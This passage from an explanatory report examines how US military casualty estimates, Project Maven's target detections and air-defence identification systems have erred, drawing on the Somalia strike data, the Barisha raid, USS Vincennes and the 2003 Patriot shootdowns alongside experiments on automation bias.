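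Gersten also recalled that when he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the threshold, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when he had a strong case. Still, it suggests that referring a decision to a superior does not guarantee a second examination of the evidence, especially if the request comes by telephone in the middle of the night.

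The Pentagon dropped the thresholds from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to better outcomes for civilians. Campaigns with lower thresholds may also be more cautious in general, so comparing them with other campaigns doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the threshold itself.

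### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the method's main exclusions. The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not cover people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, or secondary explosions from stored fuel and ammunition. The tables assume soft soil and rolling ground, and the hazard distance can be much larger on flat open ground. Staff don't have to make an estimate for tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explained a value of zero as "no chance of civilians being killed", but because of these exclusions, a strike with a value of zero could still kill civilians.

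The estimate also excludes people inside the target if staff classify the site as purely military. Analysts must count everyone in a dual-use building, one with both military and civilian functions, as a civilian unless they have better information, but they don't do this for a barracks. If staff mistake a clinic for a barracks, the estimate leaves out its patients and can be zero even for a mistake this serious.

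Estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required commands to use images no older than 90 days, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 edition requires analysts to tell the commander about the extra risk if they have no image less than 90 days old. Even a new image, which can show changes to buildings, may not show that a family has moved into one.

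A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved several of these gaps. An American guided bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to documents described by Defense Daily, planners had not made even an informal estimate just before the strike, because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres. Earlier observation had suggested that civilians were probably not inside, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days.

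The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would have refused if he had. A formal estimate might not have helped him, because it would probably have been based on the same mistaken belief about who was inside, and the method leaves out secondary explosions.

### Estimates compared with deaths

Testing the estimates properly would require comparing many of them with careful counts on the ground, and no such comparison appears to be public for American strikes. *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article co-written by Larry Lewis, an author of an earlier Joint Staff study on the subject, states that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". The estimates could be too low or too high. Where they are too high, commanders may be holding back from strikes that would harm fewer people than they fear.

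Howard told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to isolate how much one estimation tool reduced civilian casualties, because many other things affect the outcome. Lewis replied that it was practical, and that the differences he and others had observed between predicted and actual harm made it necessary. Howard has a point about cause and effect, since a fall in deaths could come from a different enemy or city. But people can check whether strikes with an estimate of 5 cause about 5 casualties without knowing why total casualties rose or fell. Lewis said strikes on buildings were a systematic problem, causing casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval.

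According to RAND, an American research institute, the armed forces have since had to make part of this comparison under a 2019 rule. Commanders must assess collateral damage after a strike, and analysts compare the result with the earlier estimate. But the assessment often relies on aerial video. In one study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, video assessments missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground later found them. A report of no visible civilian harm is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was right, although the study does not show how often video is wrong across all strikes, because these were all cases with known casualties.

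According to RAND, the American military counted 129 civilian deaths from its operations in Syria and Afghanistan combined in 2019, and outside organisations counted between 1,049 and 1,677. The outside groups use interviews, local news and social media, while the military uses its own strike records and imagery. Both counts were made after the strikes, so the gap between them does not measure the error in the estimates made beforehand. But if the military adjusts its estimation method to match counts that are too low, future estimates will also be too low, as Just Security warns.

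Counts can also take years to settle. The Pentagon's August 2026 report to Congress (Department of War, 2026) was still updating information on operations in 2018 and 2023. An approver who makes a bad decision based on a bad estimate may have left the post long before anyone finds out.

### How many casualties are too many

Even with a perfect casualty estimate, the approver would still have to decide whether the harm was excessive. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people make that judgment. They presented dilemmas about civilian deaths in attacks on legitimate military targets to laypeople and, by the Israel Democracy Institute's count, to 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers. They then examined whether people agreed with one another, responded to relevant facts, and resisted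 bias.

The abstract of *Unreliable Protection* (2020) reports that the experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to relevant facts. But the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance in real cases.

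Two lawyers might both become more cautious when an estimate rises from 6 to 18, yet one might still accept 18 while the other would have refused 6. Real reviewers have rules of engagement and colleagues to consult, so they may agree more often than survey respondents. The study is still a reason to take casualty thresholds seriously. A threshold can't determine what is proportionate, but it makes commanders with very different personal limits refer the same cases to their superiors.

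### A number without a range

The standard American result lists the level, "low" or "high", the class of weapon, any restrictions, and casualty figures for day, night and special events. The form has no space for a range around those figures. In the earlier example, if the area held from 5 to 60 people, the estimate would range from 1.5 to 18 casualties. An approver who sees only "6" cannot tell that the strike might cross the threshold of 10.

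The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid staff to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and they require analysts to tell the commander about assumptions and uncertainties, either on the graphic or aloud. Public sources don't show how thoroughly analysts do this when they work through a long strike list.

No published experiment seems to have also asked approvers to judge the same strike once with a single number and once with a range. A range might make them ask for newer imagery, but it might also let them pick whichever end suits the decision they already prefer. The Mosul investigation suggests that the expected number of civilians matters to approvers, but the general in that case had been told too little, so it is not an example of an approver trusting a figure too much.

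The strongest argument for the method holds even if the exact number is wrong. When analysts compare a large bomb with a small one on the same street, both estimates use the same guess about the population, so the ranking may be sound even if neither total is. The method also makes trained staff in every command look for the same protected objects and record their assumptions in the target folder, where a lawyer or an investigator can find them. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended casualty thresholds on similar grounds, as a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian deaths. The 2014 doctrine from CICDE, the French forces' joint centre for concepts and doctrine, also presents estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction.

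These benefits shrink when time is short. If a target appears suddenly, an air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate and report it by voice, so the approver may have only a few spoken words to judge it by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain and a written record of the estimate for later review.

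## How accurate the detections are and what happened when they were first used

Success estimates and collateral damage estimates both assume that somebody has identified the target correctly. When software finds the target in an image or video, identification begins with a detection, such as a yellow box on Maven's map. How much a reviewer should rely on these detections depends on how often they are right, and there is little public evidence on this, most of it old.

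### Tanks, snow and missing figures

The accuracy figures of 84% for human analysts and about 60% for Maven come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. The Kyiv Independent's account of that reporting says the figures are for identifying a tank, and that Maven's drops to 30% in snow. No later accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, notes that the project has a secret budget and has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. The models may have improved a good deal since 2024, so these figures are a poor measure of the software that American forces used against Iran.

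The algorithms were weak early on partly because their training images did not match the battlefield. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, mentions that they struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the project cut the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

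The 60% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that Maven finds 60 of every 100 tanks in the pictures, or that 60 of every 100 boxes labelled "tank" contain one. These two rates can be very different. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. A model that finds 60% of the tanks marks 12 of them. If it also labels 2% of the other 980 vehicles as tanks, it adds about 20 false boxes, and only 12 of the about 32 boxes, or 38%, are right.

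If the published figures are the share of tanks found, the benefit of the software depends on how people use it. The following table assumes that analysts and software miss tanks independently, and it ignores boxes the software draws around things that aren't tanks.

| How the analyst works | Tanks found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Searches the pictures without software | 84 |
| Searches the pictures, then adds the tanks that only the software found | about 94 |
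| Looks only inside the software's boxes | about 50 |

The last row shows an omission error on a large scale. An analyst who stops searching wherever the software draws no box does much worse than one working without it.

### When a model is confident and wrong

Vision models usually attach a confidence score to each detection. A reviewer could use these scores to decide which detections to check, but only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the detections scored at 90% are correct, about 60% of those scored at 60% are correct, and so on.

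Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program for recognising targets that performed badly when testers changed its sensor. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, spoke about it in 2021. The program first used a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then switched to another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident, which Simpson called "confidently wrong". Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

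The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the share of correct detections, here 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. A reviewer who believed the scores would expect about 10 errors in 100 detections, but there would be 75. If most of the wrong detections had scores near 90%, a filter that passed only detections scoring above 80% would still have let most of the errors through.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. A model calculates its score from patterns learned in training, and a new camera angle can change the picture without lowering the score. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls algorithms "brittle" if they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Developers of driverless cars can deal with brittleness by collecting more pictures of pedestrians. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to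 get, so developers of military models increasingly train them on artificial images.

A model's scores can be well calibrated on average and still be misleading in particular conditions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in the desert and 30% of the time in snow, and its developers test it on equal numbers of images from each. If it gives every detection a score of 60%, its calibration looks perfect over the whole test, but the score is 30 points too low in the desert and 30 points too high in snow. A reviewer working in a Ukrainian winter needs to know how the model performs in snow, and the developers can measure that only if they have labelled images of snowy terrain.

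Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. This precaution is reasonable, but its value depends on what the operator can see and how much time they have to look.

### Maven in Somalia

Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi reports that their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the landscape should at least have resembled the training footage. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". She presumably means the risks to the American military, since a mistaken strike is just as deadly for Somalis.

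According to Kraus, the first users, who were special operators, found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, but its detections were still wrong more than half the time. Ignoring a tool with that record is closer to calibrated trust than to algorithm aversion. That record also makes the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' early praise of Maven's "frankly incredible success" look premature.

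In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what happened to civilians after the software was introduced, which The Intercept titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It compares the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after. It uses the Airwars database, which, according to The Intercept (2020), draws on official statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal military documents. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the figures in that summary.

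| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. This estimate is based on the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, at which 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

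The change in the share of harmful strikes could be chance. Based on the fractions, roughly 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and 31 in the second. A standard test suggests that a difference at least this large would appear about three times in ten even if the risk per strike had stayed the same. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded fractions and treats the strikes as independent. Still, it means the evidence that the number of strikes rose is much stronger than the evidence that each strike became more likely to harm civilians.

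### Other explanations for the rise

The United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia nine months before Maven arrived. American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. They could target suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if those members posed a threat to the United States. In March 2017, The New York Times reported that President Trump had designated parts of the country as areas of "active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US Africa Command could now kill anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

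Yearly counts fit this explanation well. Amnesty International counted 14 air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The number more than doubled in 2017, almost entirely before Maven reached Baledogle. Later changes also followed policy more closely than technology. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second. Maven spread throughout the military during Biden's presidency, yet strikes in Somalia fell by about three quarters. Strikes rose again in 2025, and a spokeswoman for Africa Command confirmed that the increase corresponded to a new directive giving commanders more authority, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia*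 (2026).

Reporting may also have changed. When Airwars took over the Somalia data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, it added ground operations and newly released documents. It estimated 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, compared with the Bureau's 10 to 58. A wider search can raise a death toll severalfold. It wouldn't bias a before-and-after comparison if it raised every year's count equally, but Amnesty investigated strikes from 2017 and 2018, and older strikes may have left fewer traces. Many deaths in any period may still go unrecorded. Mobile phones often fail in rural Somalia because al-Shabaab forces the local carrier to suspend service (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

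The evidence is also stronger for some deaths than for others. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that it rates as fairly sourced or that the United States has confirmed, and 244 to 407 if it includes every local allegation. The minimums in the before-and-after comparison add up to 104 for four years alone, which is more than the minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007, so the comparison probably includes incidents with weaker sources.

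The periods also do not separate strikes with AI from strikes without it. The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, and the "after" period includes time when the operators had disconnected the software. Any effect Maven had, good or bad, would be harder to see because some strikes in the second period did not use it. The number of American strikes the algorithms assisted is still classified.

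The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". Its narrower claim, that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, holds up. The software may still have reduced harm, since deaths under looser rules might have risen even more without it. The data also do not support the stronger claim, which the headline might suggest, that AI caused the deaths. Maven could have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets, but only if it produced detections that operators used. Accounts of its first months in Somalia make a large early effect unlikely.

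The Pentagon could test the question much better than outsiders can. Kraus reports that Maven had reached more than 60 sites in 2018. If these sites received it at different times, analysts could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The military can also determine what happened in individual cases. When Airwars asked about a strike in Iraq in February 2024, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found no indication of AI "at any point in the targeting process".

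The published analysis contains no reply from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures for Somalia. In 2019, Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Amnesty had just published evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes. The United States has since confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia. Public data on recent strikes will be even harder to get, because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty assessments with reporters in 2025.

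### The car at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press in a car with two friends. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi reports, drawing on Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

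As far as anyone can tell from this account, the detection was correct. There was a vehicle, and the software found it when people had not. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat told NPR, the mistake was to conclude that the vehicle was a threat. A tank on a battlefield is usually a military target, so identifying it correctly does most of the work. A car isn't, and its occupants may be fighters or people on their way home. The chance that a box marks a real threat is

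chance that the label is right × chance that an object of that kind is a threat.

If one car in ten near a raid carries fighters, and a model's "car" labels are correct 60% of the time, then only 6% of the boxes it labels as cars show a car carrying fighters. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% increases this to only 9.5%. Identifying which cars carry fighters requires other evidence, such as where a car came from, what its occupants are doing and whether they are armed.

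The software may have made the commander more suspicious. A car may look more threatening when it appears on a screen, in a box drawn by a system built to find enemy vehicles, than when a person notices it. That would be a kind of automation bias, because the commander would be treating a correct detection as evidence of hostility. But no public source reports what the commander saw, whether the label was "vehicle" or something more specific, or how long the decision took. A commander without the software might have made the same choice after noticing the car in the middle of a dangerous raid.

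The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, so it does not accept that it made a mistake. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

Supporters of Maven point to cases in which better detection could have saved people. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Human observers do misidentify people. In a 2018 strike in Somalia, an American task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man, according to the Pulitzer Center. A model that reliably distinguished children from adults might have prevented that strike if someone had checked its output and believed it.

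Other errors would occur even if detection were perfect. A model can outline a building exactly without showing who uses it. This seems to have been the problem in the 2026 strike on the Minab school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment that pointed to outdated intelligence maps.

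## Two air-defence disasters: USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

Little is public about what the commander at Barisha saw before he called in the attack. Investigators learned much more about two older air-defence disasters. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their own instruments showed climbing normally. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system shot down two friendly jets they had mistaken for missiles.

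### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was bound for Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which joins radar, computers and displays, detected the plane at 10:17 local time, 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it.

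The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Much of it concerns identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Mode II codes are military, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. The only code on the tapes for Flight 655 is a Mode III code, and the tapes show its altitude rising steadily.

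| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) | What the crew reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | A possible F-14 fighter, with a Mode II code |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | An F-14, reported to the task force commander |
| 10:22 | 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet, in one operator's memory |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Falling altitude, reported soon after this point |
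| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, in several memories |

An operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast. The F-14 label came from a stray signal. The identification supervisor queried the airliner through a separate indicator, which received replies from a fixed distance unless he changed the setting by hand. He left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The reply contained a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the aircraft on the large shared display.

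Several people had a chance to correct the mistake. One operator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both kinds of code. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in another time zone and the airliner was late. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", or commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

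Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the fight against the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. He had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The reports of falling altitude reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

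### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of how algorithm aversion can cause harm. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, has published the opposite account, in which Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

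The investigation supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The system gave the crew an altitude, a speed, a course and a transponder code, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. A person had entered the "F-14" label that appeared on the display.

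Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew had correct data and acted against it. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, found that the captain's chief adviser on air threats never checked the altitude on the console directly in front of him, so he can hardly have rejected it. He relied too much on his colleagues' reports rather than on a machine, and told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The identification supervisor's error was closer to automation bias because he trusted a misleading readout, but the equipment had received a real signal, which he attached to the wrong aircraft.

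### Stress, expectation and the display

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist helped Fogarty explain why the crew's reports differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April. Stress and fatigue could have made it harder to question the story.

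Fogarty suggested a simpler explanation for the reported dive. The operator might have read out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his screen. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have believed the aircraft was descending, even without expecting an attack.

The displays also made errors harder to catch. The captain's large screens did not show live altitude, so he had to ask for it or look at a smaller readout. One screen showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was inside the corridor but more than three miles from its centre, and Rogers counted that distance against it.

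The nearby frigate USS Sides offers a rough comparison. Its crew saw the aircraft climbing with a Mode III code, and two of them recalled judging that it was carrying pilgrims. Their captain decided it was no threat to his ship. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of stress from those of expectation or display design. Expectation seems to best explain why the Vincennes crew concluded that the aircraft was a fighter, and the displays help explain why so few of them noticed the contrary evidence.

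The inquiry established what the aircraft did more firmly than what people saw. Analysts could not recover the console actions of the captain or his air adviser, and the medical team arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Some of the crew's memories also came from the wrong moment. Several of them recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Without the tapes, the mistaken account might have survived. Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

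The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report decided the matter, given the other uncertainties and how little time was left. He also argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because they would still have assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved Flight 655.

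Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train with simulated civilian traffic and asked for research into combat stress. Crowe added that the display should show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". The Defense Secretary approved the amended report and sent it to the Navy for action, but his approval does not show which changes were made on the ships. The task force in the Gulf had already revised its radio warnings, which had not made clear which aircraft they were meant for. Crist issued the air adviser a letter of censure, but the Defense Secretary ordered it withdrawn.

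### The Tornado and the missing replies

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them on their radar screen. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

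The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the symbol was wrong. The Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight path and other features, including a failure to answer IFF queries. The Tornado's descent met the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to use.

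Two kinds of IFF (identification friend or foe) could have saved the Tornado. The Patriot's query in Mode 4, an encrypted code, went unanswered, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could not use the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were working largely cut off, but it was still the crew who launched the missile, not the computer.

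The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence found that a short delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could have died while waiting. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, whereas the Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained. Both could be true, since a fully trained soldier may have seen few false alarms in combat.

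Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew made a commission error, because they acted on a wrong classification, but it is less clear whether they showed automation bias. They had little evidence against the classification, and the lack of a reply to their IFF query supported it. The British inquiry identifies training to trust the system as a contributing factor, but it also lists seven others, including airspace planning and the rules of engagement. It does not measure how much each one mattered, so it can't show whether a more sceptical crew would have held fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Patriot with Aegis and attributes more of the problem to the organisation, whose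 training and procedures can create the bias.

### The F/A-18 and the limits of the public record

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command's published summary did not explain the misidentification or detail the violations. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the summary came out more than 20 months after the shootdown.

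The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that one of the two jets appeared as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must therefore have been the second. The board describes the Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". Its public summary does not give the mode that the batteries were using on 2 April, how long the soldiers had to intervene, or whether the F/A-18's transponder replied. The board also warns that investigators often lacked enough data to identify exact causes.

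These gaps make the F/A-18 shootdown weak evidence of automation bias. It would be a clear example if the soldiers skipped a check because they trusted the screen, but not if they misunderstood an order or the system fired before they could stop it.

### How far a crew should trust the symbol

The Defense Science Board's strongest argument concerns the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so even a very low false-alarm rate could have produced many of the warnings that crews saw. The table below uses invented error rates and assumes that the system detects every real missile.

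| Real missiles | Sorties wrongly classified as missiles | False alarms | Share of missile warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 96% |

The same software deserves far more trust in the last row of the table than in the second. The board thought that the Patriot's automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount. Teaching crews to trust the system was reasonable for a war with such attacks but dangerous in a war without them. A crew could not have told from the symbol alone how much to trust the system.

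Automation also had benefits. Eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles succeeded and the ninth probably did too, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Slower, more manual control might have saved the jets but let a missile through.

The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and improving links between air-defence units. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon still had to do more to reduce the risk. By then the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was calling for battalion-level simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence was already carrying out its own recommendations in 2004, including an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.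 But friendly fire in air defence has not ended. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* recounts how an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 during the carrier Truman's 2024–25 deployment.

### Why a planned strike is different

Rogers and the Patriot crew believed that holding fire could kill them. An officer approving a strike on a fuel depot can usually wait. If the only aim is to minimise expected deaths, and every life counts equally, firing makes sense when the chance that the target is hostile exceeds

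deaths from a mistaken shot ÷ (deaths from a mistaken shot + deaths from wrongly holding fire).

If either mistake would kill 100 people, the threshold is 50%. If a day's delay in striking the depot would instead lead to only one death on average, the threshold rises to about 99%. Real rules of engagement do not use this formula, but it explains why a level of doubt that might be acceptable in air defence could be far too high for a planned strike. Sudden targets fall in between, especially when they threaten troops nearby.

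Extra time helps only if someone uses it to find new evidence. An approaching aircraft changes altitude and course, so a crew can learn something new by waiting even a few seconds, but an old target record looks the same after an hour. Air-defence crews may also learn of their mistakes sooner than people who work from target records. On the day of the Vincennes shootdown, the task force heard that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

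## Experiments on workload and deadlines

Experimenters can vary the number of aircraft on a screen and the time people have to decide, whereas investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns could only reconstruct the minutes beforehand. Most experiments on tasks close to strike planning have measured how well people coped with the workload. Only a few deliberately gave people wrong recommendations to see whether they would reject them.

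### Redirecting missiles in flight

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect after launch. The Navy expected to fire as many as 128 missiles in one strike, some of which would circle until a new target appeared. When an enemy air-defence launcher switched on its radar, an operator would have minutes to decide which missile to divert. Missy Cummings, the former Navy aviator who has warned about brittle algorithms, studied how much of that decision to give to software.

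Cummings began with a paper test, which she and Guerlain describe in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. They gave 64 engineering students a printed grid of missiles and targets and timed how long they took to choose a missile for a new target. Each student did this once with the data alone and once with a computer's ranking of three possible missiles. For half of the students the ranking was wrong, because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not use.

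The ranking made the students significantly faster but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. Students given a wrong ranking made significantly more errors than those given a correct one (p = 0.024). They were also no slower, although people who notice a conflict might be expected to stop and work it out.

This is only suggestive evidence of automation bias. The students with the wrong ranking had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain also compared different students using a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same person, so the p-value is only approximate. They write that the result does not establish cause and effect.

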